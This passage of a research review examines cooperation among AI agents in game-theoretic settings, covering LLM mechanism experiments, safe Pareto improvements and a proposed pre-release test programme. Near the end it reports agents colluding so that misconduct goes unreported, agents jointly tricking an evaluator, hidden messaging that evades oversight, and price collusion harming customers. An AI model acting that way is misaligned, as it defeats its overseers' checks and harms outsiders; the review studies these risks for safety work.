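| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Repetition secured about 77% of the possible gain in the prisoner's dilemma but only a third in the three-player public goods game, where retaliation also hurts cooperators. Contracts secured about 88% in the public goods game.

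Reputation did worst because the models made poor use of it. They cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the last round than with partners who had no record, so players gain little from building a good record. In the prisoner's dilemma, reputation also tended to work better when future rounds were less likely, the opposite of what one would expect from the incentives. The extra information in the extended version lowered the overall score, but in the prisoner's dilemma it helped in some settings and hurt in others.

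### Does competition between models undermine cooperation?

If cooperative models earn less than selfish ones, users will switch to the selfish ones. To test this, Tewolde and colleagues started with equal shares of the six agents and let those with higher payoffs spread over 1,000 steps. Without a mechanism, cooperation started low and almost disappeared. With repetition, mediation or contracts, it rose to nearly 100%. They could not run this test on reputation, because partners change every round and no fixed pair of models has its own payoff.

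Cooperation rose because the mechanisms made it profitable, and agents that used them badly did worse. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to a mediator even when doing so would have raised their payoff. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B had the highest average payoff in the equal mix, 1.78, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned 0.85, less than the 1 it would have earned if everyone had defected. Contracts can therefore raise the total payoff and still leave one side worse off. After selection, when fewer agents broke the agreements, Claude's payoff was 1.15 and Qwen's was 1.47.

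This kind of pressure is mild, because it only changes the shares of six fixed agents. None of them had trained to find weaknesses in the mechanisms, as the small Qwen model did with GPT-OSS-120B. An agent trained this way might write an unfair contract that looks fair, or persuade others to vote for a bad mediator. Tewolde and colleagues leave purpose-built agents to future work. Their averages combine many games, but they ran each combination of models only three times.

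### Mechanisms in the stag hunt and chicken

Tewolde and colleagues also ran the stag hunt, where two players who hunt stag together earn 5 each. Reputation, the weakest mechanism in the other games, was the most effective here:

| Mechanism | Average payoff in the stag hunt |
|---|---|
| None | 3.67 |
| Repetition | 4.79 |
| Reputation | 4.96 |
| Extended reputation | 4.89 |
| Mediation | 4.71 |
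| Contracts | 4.33 |

This is likely because players in a stag hunt have no incentive to cheat and only need to know whether their partner will turn up, which they can judge directly from a record of past hunts. Contracts added complexity that GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B handled badly, and both models averaged only 3.53 with contracts. Selection raised the average to 5 even without a mechanism, because agents that hunt stag do best among others that do the same.

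The proof for mediators covers chicken, although the experiments did not include it. With Hutter's payoffs, mutual swerving gives each driver 30, more than the 22.5 from the mixed equilibrium. A mediator could swerve for both drivers if both delegate, and swerve with probability 3/4 for a driver who delegates alone. A driver who does not delegate when the other does then averages 22.5 whether he swerves or goes straight, so each driver prefers to delegate if the other does.

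However, if a driver expects the other to go straight without delegating, he would earn −7.5 by delegating and 0 by swerving. The two outcomes in which only one driver swerves therefore remain equilibria. Each driver also has a reason to propose a mediator that favours him, so the conflict could reappear in the vote.

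## What would make such agents safe to deploy?

Mediators and contracts can give agents a reason to cooperate, but a principal who delegates real decisions to an agent needs more than a high cooperation rate in tests. The opposing agent that the principal inspects must be the one that later acts. A clash over who gives way must not end in disaster. The principal's own agent must be hard to exploit, must pursue what the principal actually wants, and must not gain at the expense of people outside the game. No current method meets all five conditions, and some of the conditions conflict with each other.

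### Is the inspected agent the one that acts?

Hutter's agents cooperate because each can calculate how the other will act. A principal could exploit this by showing its rival an agent that reciprocates cooperation, then secretly replacing it with one that always defects. With Hutter's payoffs for the prisoner's dilemma, the swap would earn the principal 40 instead of 30 and leave the rival with 0.

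Publishing a digital fingerprint of the network's weights would let the rival check that the weights are still the same, but an agent's behaviour can change without any change to its weights. Weis and colleagues' agents adapt within a game while their weights stay fixed, and ShapeLLM keeps its memory in the prompt. The rival would therefore have to check the prompt and the memory as well.

The inspection also has to reveal what the agent will do. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux and colleagues give a counting rule for this. If a player can hide every possible change of action, each possible inspection result must be consistent with at least as many programs as there are actions. With eight programs and two actions, an inspection with five or more possible results must therefore reveal at least one such change. The rule offers little assurance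 for neural networks, because there are vastly more possible networks than inspection results.

The timing of commitments also matters, because two drivers in chicken may both commit to going straight if each can commit before being able to check the other's commitment.

Most methods that rely on inspection assume that it works, as Clifton and Riché's theorem does. DUOS and SHAPER don't need inspection because they learn from the opponent's moves, but this can't secure cooperation in a one-shot game, where there are no earlier moves to learn from.

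### Making conflict cheaper without deciding who wins

Even perfect inspection doesn't settle which driver should swerve in a game of chicken. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) describes someone who can either let Alice and Bob play chicken or have each receive $5. Which option is better depends on how they would play chicken, and there may be no good way to predict that. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the game that leaves no player worse off, however they would have played the original.

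Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, describe two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want a desert with oil. Each appoints a representative, who can demand the desert or refrain, with or without an army. Bringing an army is better whatever the other side does, so both representatives bring one and face a game of chicken:

| | Bobbesia demands | Bobbesia refrains |
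|---|---|---|
| **Aliceland demands** | −3, −3 (war) | 2, 0 |
| **Aliceland refrains** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If neither side has an army, the payoffs are the same except that when both make demands, each country gets 1 instead of going to war. The countries can therefore tell their representatives to come without armies but to treat two demands as if they were still worth −3. The representatives then face the same payoffs as before and should make the same choices. Each country now gets 1 where they would have gone to war, and the other outcomes stay the same.

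The false payoff is essential because, if the representatives used the real payoffs, demanding would be the better reply to either choice, so both would demand and each country would get 1. A country that had expected the other to refrain would get 1 instead of 2, so it would reject the deal.

In the mixed equilibrium, each representative demands a quarter of the time and war breaks out in one game in sixteen. The new instructions raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. The countries can agree to them without predicting these frequencies or payoffs. They only need to assume that representatives ignore options that are worse whatever the other side does, and play two games the same way if the games differ only in labels and in the scale or zero point of the payoffs. Each country's instructions must also apply only if the other country gives matching ones. Otherwise, a country could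 send its army against an unarmed neighbour.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) applies a similar idea to programs that read each other. If their default choices would lead to an inefficient outcome, the programs replace it with one that is better for both.

### A bet that prevents the crash

The countries had an extra option, which was to arrive without an army. Hutter's drivers have only two actions, and neither is always worse than the other. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) point out that most earlier methods fail in such games, and they propose bringing in an outsider who is willing to bet.

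With Hutter's payoffs, it works as follows. The drivers play chicken on paper, while on the road they always swerve and earn 60 in total. They then make payments so that each driver ends up with what the paper result would have given them. Any money left over goes to an outsider who bought the right to it beforehand:

| Result on paper | Drivers end up with | Outsider receives |
|---|---|---|
| Both swerve | 30 each | 0 |
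| One swerves | 0 and 40 | 20 |
| Neither swerves | −30 each | 120 |

If the outsider expects the mixed equilibrium, the right is worth 15. The drivers split this price, which raises each driver's average from 22.5 to 30, the payoff for mutual swerving. Both would be better off even at a much lower price.

Payments between the drivers alone can't achieve this. Mutual swerving already has the highest total, so its payoffs have to stay at 30. The game stays equivalent only if all of a driver's payoffs are rescaled and shifted in the same way, and any such change that raises the payoffs below 30 while keeping 30 fixed would also lower the 40.

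The bet requires that the outsider have no influence on the game and that the drivers make no other commitments before the sale, since they could use those to raise the price by making a crash on paper more likely. The drivers also must not draw conclusions about each other from the price. The scheme assumes that people can transfer payoffs to each other, which is doubtful when a crash kills people.

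### Why safe Pareto improvements may not be enough

The assumption that players treat equivalent games alike is plausible for skilled human negotiators but doubtful for learning agents. A LOLA agent with a fixed η can behave differently when every payoff is multiplied by ten, and language models have favoured the outcome listed first. If the agents play the new game differently, one principal could end up worse off. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025), which studies commitments that others can verify afterwards, relies on the same assumption.

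The principals also have to agree on which improvement to use. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine another unarmed option under which Aliceland gets the desert if both sides demand it. Aliceland would prefer this version and Bobbesia the original. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that a player can accept whichever improvement the other side proposes and still gain from avoiding war. But, as in other bargaining problems, this flexibility encourages the other side to make proposals that favor itself. In random games with three to nine actions per player, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that payments made safe improvements much more common but tended to make it harder to choose between them.

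Safe Pareto improvements also cannot secure every gain. In one of Oesterheld and Conitzer's games, the players are equally likely to end up with payoffs of (4, 0) or (0, 4), and could instead agree on 3 each. That would raise each player's average payoff from 2 to 3, but no safe Pareto improvement can guarantee it, because the player who would have got 4 would get only 3.

None of the learning methods in earlier sections includes a safe Pareto improvement, and adding one would require verified commitments, which those methods also lack.

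### Can an agent promise to cooperate with strangers?

A principal can't know in advance every partner its agent will meet. Bandyopadhyay, Çelikok and Loftin (2025), in *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate*, ask what an agent can guarantee when its partners also learn and keep their payoffs private. Their example is an AI system that assists surgeons, some of whom prefer to work fast and others cautiously. They assume that the partners come from a population with two properties:

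- **Consistency:** whatever the other player does, a member earns on average almost as much as its best single action would have earned against the same moves.
- **Compatibility:** two members who play each other do about as well as in some equilibrium of the one-shot game that no other equilibrium improves on for both.

Neither consistency nor compatibility is enough by itself. A consistent partner whose payoff depends only on what the AI agent does may never reveal what it wants. Compatible partners may punish a single mistake for the rest of the game. Even partners with both properties may recognise each other by an arbitrary code that a newcomer cannot guess. A ten-move code with three options per move has 59,049 possible versions.

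The agent therefore needs recordings of members playing each other. In Bandyopadhyay and colleagues' "imitate-then-commit" method, the agent copies a typical member for the first m rounds, so that the partner responds as it would to another member. It then commits to fixed probabilities based on those rounds, and a consistent partner learns a good reply.

The guarantee limits how far the partner's average payoff can fall short of a benchmark. The shortfall is at most the error allowed by the two assumptions plus an imitation error. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, there are N actions and the agent has K recordings, the imitation error is at most

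N^(2(m+1)) × m × log K / K.

With two actions and five rounds of imitation, this is informative (below 1) only with more than about 255,000 recordings, and with a million it is still 0.28. The method still improves on copying a member throughout, because the number of recordings needed grows exponentially with the length of the imitation phase rather than the whole interaction.

The guarantee protects the partner, however, and not the agent's own principal. Its benchmark is the partner's payoff in the worst equilibrium that counts as compatible. In the one-shot versions of the three standard games, that is:

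| Game | Benchmark for the partner | Payoff from mutual cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 10 | 30 |
| Chicken | 0 | 30 |
| Stag hunt | 4 | 4 |

The guarantee is therefore weakest in the games where cooperation is most difficult. Consistency also excludes many agents that cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. If two agents always cooperate, each could have earned 40 instead of 30 by defecting against the same moves, so neither counts as consistent. Tit-for-tat fails this test because the definition doesn't account for how the opponent would have reacted.

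Bandyopadhyay and colleagues also describe agents that monitor their own losses and switch to a standard learning rule when the losses exceed a limit. This protects an agent from a persistent defector in the prisoner's dilemma. In chicken, an agent using the fallback rule would learn to swerve when facing a driver who never does, which limits its losses but doesn't deter the opponent.

For other methods, such as DUOS and Advantage Alignment, the evidence that agents resist exploitation comes from training new opponents against them. Opponents trained for longer or with a different algorithm might still find a weakness.

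### Does the agent serve its principal?

All these methods take the payoffs as given, so the principal has to get them right. Suppose that a crash in chicken really gives each principal −300, but their agents learned from Hutter's payoffs, where it gives −30. If the agents play the mixed equilibrium for those payoffs, each swerves 75% of the time, so they crash once in sixteen encounters and each principal averages 5.6 instead of the expected 22.5. With the correct payoff, each agent would swerve about 97% of the time.

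A principal may also have a reason to give its agent false payoffs. In chicken, an agent that treats crashes as harmless is visibly committed to going straight, so its principal can get 40 by using an agent whose goals differ from the principal's own. The representatives of Aliceland and Bobbesia also used a false payoff, but both countries had agreed to it, and it replaced a war with a harmless outcome. A principal should therefore judge an agent by its results, measured in the principal's own payoffs, and not only by how closely the agent's training reward matches those payoffs.

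The agent's own payoff needs a separate check. The imitate-then-commit method, for example, measures success by the partner's payoff. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues expect that what is good for the partner will usually be good for the agent too, but their theorem doesn't require it. In a negotiation, a principal could end up with an agent that gives everything away.

### When cooperation harms outsiders

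Two firms that stop competing have solved their own prisoner's dilemma at their customers' expense. In a Cournot market, firms choose how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. Suppose that two firms have no costs and that the price is 12 minus their total output:

| Each firm produces | Price | Profit per firm | Customers' total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 32 |
| 3 | 6 | 18 | 18 |

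If only one firm cuts its output to 3, it earns 15 and the other earns 20, so the choice between 3 and 4 is a prisoner's dilemma. By Todorov and colleagues' formula, naive learners need a coupling of 3/7 to move towards cooperation. Cooperation would earn the firms 4 more in total, but it would reduce their customers' gain, which is what the goods are worth to them minus what they pay, by 14. This would look like a success in a test that measured only the firms' payoffs.

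Some evidence suggests that this concern is more than theoretical. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al.) uses Germany's retail petrol market as a case study of algorithmic collusion. *Institutional AI* (2026) examines collusion between language models in Cournot markets and lists the boundary between harmful collusion and beneficial cooperation as an open problem. But high prices alone don't prove collusion, because costs or demand may have changed. The opponent-shaping experiments in earlier sections did not include customers, so they provide little evidence about how readily those methods would lead to price collusion.

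Hammond and colleagues distinguish three ways groups of agents fail: miscoordination, conflict and collusion. They also name seven factors that can contribute to these failures: information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency, and weak security between agents. Giving agents more information about each other could reduce conflict between them but make collusion easier.

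Duclaux and colleagues argue that cooperation can be a problem among AI systems that are supposed to check one another. If each agent is tempted to report the other but both do better when neither does, mutual cooperation means that misconduct goes unreported. In their experiments with simple programs, full cooperation appeared once transparency passed a threshold, so they recommend controlling what such agents can learn about each other. They also cite reports, including one published in August by the evaluation organisation METR, that AI agents worked together to trick an evaluator in the July 2026 Hugging Face incident.

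Keeping agents ignorant of each other also has drawbacks. If they learn nothing about each other in a one-shot game, neither can make its cooperation depend on the other's, so they are left with mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma and the risk of a crash in chicken. For Aliceland and Bobbesia, the same kind of failure means a war, which also harms outsiders.

How much agents should know about each other depends on their task. Two agents negotiating a ceasefire need to verify each other's commitments, while two competing sellers, or an agent and its overseer, may need to be kept from learning about each other. An independent auditor could inspect both sides without sharing what it finds. However, *Institutional AI* notes that agents can evade simple oversight by hiding messages in ordinary-looking communication, so restricting official access may not be enough.

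### A test programme before release

Tests of a single agent can't show how a group of agents will behave, as *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) points out for hazards such as collusion and cascading errors. A developer could begin with these six games:

| Game | Variations | Signs of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | one-shot and repeated | persistent losses to defectors; defection against reliable reciprocators |
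| Chicken | crash payoffs of −30, −100 and −300 | crashes; yielding to every opponent that refuses to swerve |
| Stag hunt | a hare worth 1 or 3 | settling on hare from starting points where naive learners reach stag |
| Asymmetric concert game | partners with utilitarian and egalitarian norms | going to different concerts |
| Cournot market | two to ten firms | lower total output and higher prices than under competition |
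| Trust-and-Split | messages allowed | greedy requests; lies about the rules |

In each game, the agent should face a copy of itself, agents trained by the same method in separate runs, naive learners, agents trained by several other shaping methods, and opponents that never cooperate. It should also face an opponent trained to exploit it. If the method relies on inspecting the opponent, the testers should sometimes swap the opponent after the inspection and record how often the agent notices and how much it loses.

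Where a game allows larger groups, testers should run it with three, five and ten players as well as two. They should also run it with the new agent as one member of the group, as half of the group and as the whole group, because a method that works among copies of the same agent may fail when that agent is outnumbered. Testers should check whether the agent's retaliation hits the defector or mostly hurts players who cooperated.

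Testing should also include relabelling the actions, changing their order and multiplying the payoffs by ten. None of this alters the incentives, so large changes in the agent's behaviour would suggest that a safe Pareto improvement can't be relied on with it.

Each test report should give the agent's payoff, its partners' payoffs, the effect on outsiders and the worst outcomes, because a good average can hide a rare disaster. If ten training runs produce no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that upper bound to 1% takes about 300 runs without a failure. For a single trained agent, 3,000 independent encounters without a crash would put the upper bound on its crash rate at about one in 1,000 against the opponents tested.

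The developer should set the acceptable limits before testing and count every run, including those where training breaks down. They should test the version that will be deployed, with the same prompt, memory and tools. If the agent continues to learn after release, they need to repeat the tests at regular intervals and whenever a new shaping method appears, since the new method may exploit older agents as M-FOS exploited LOLA.
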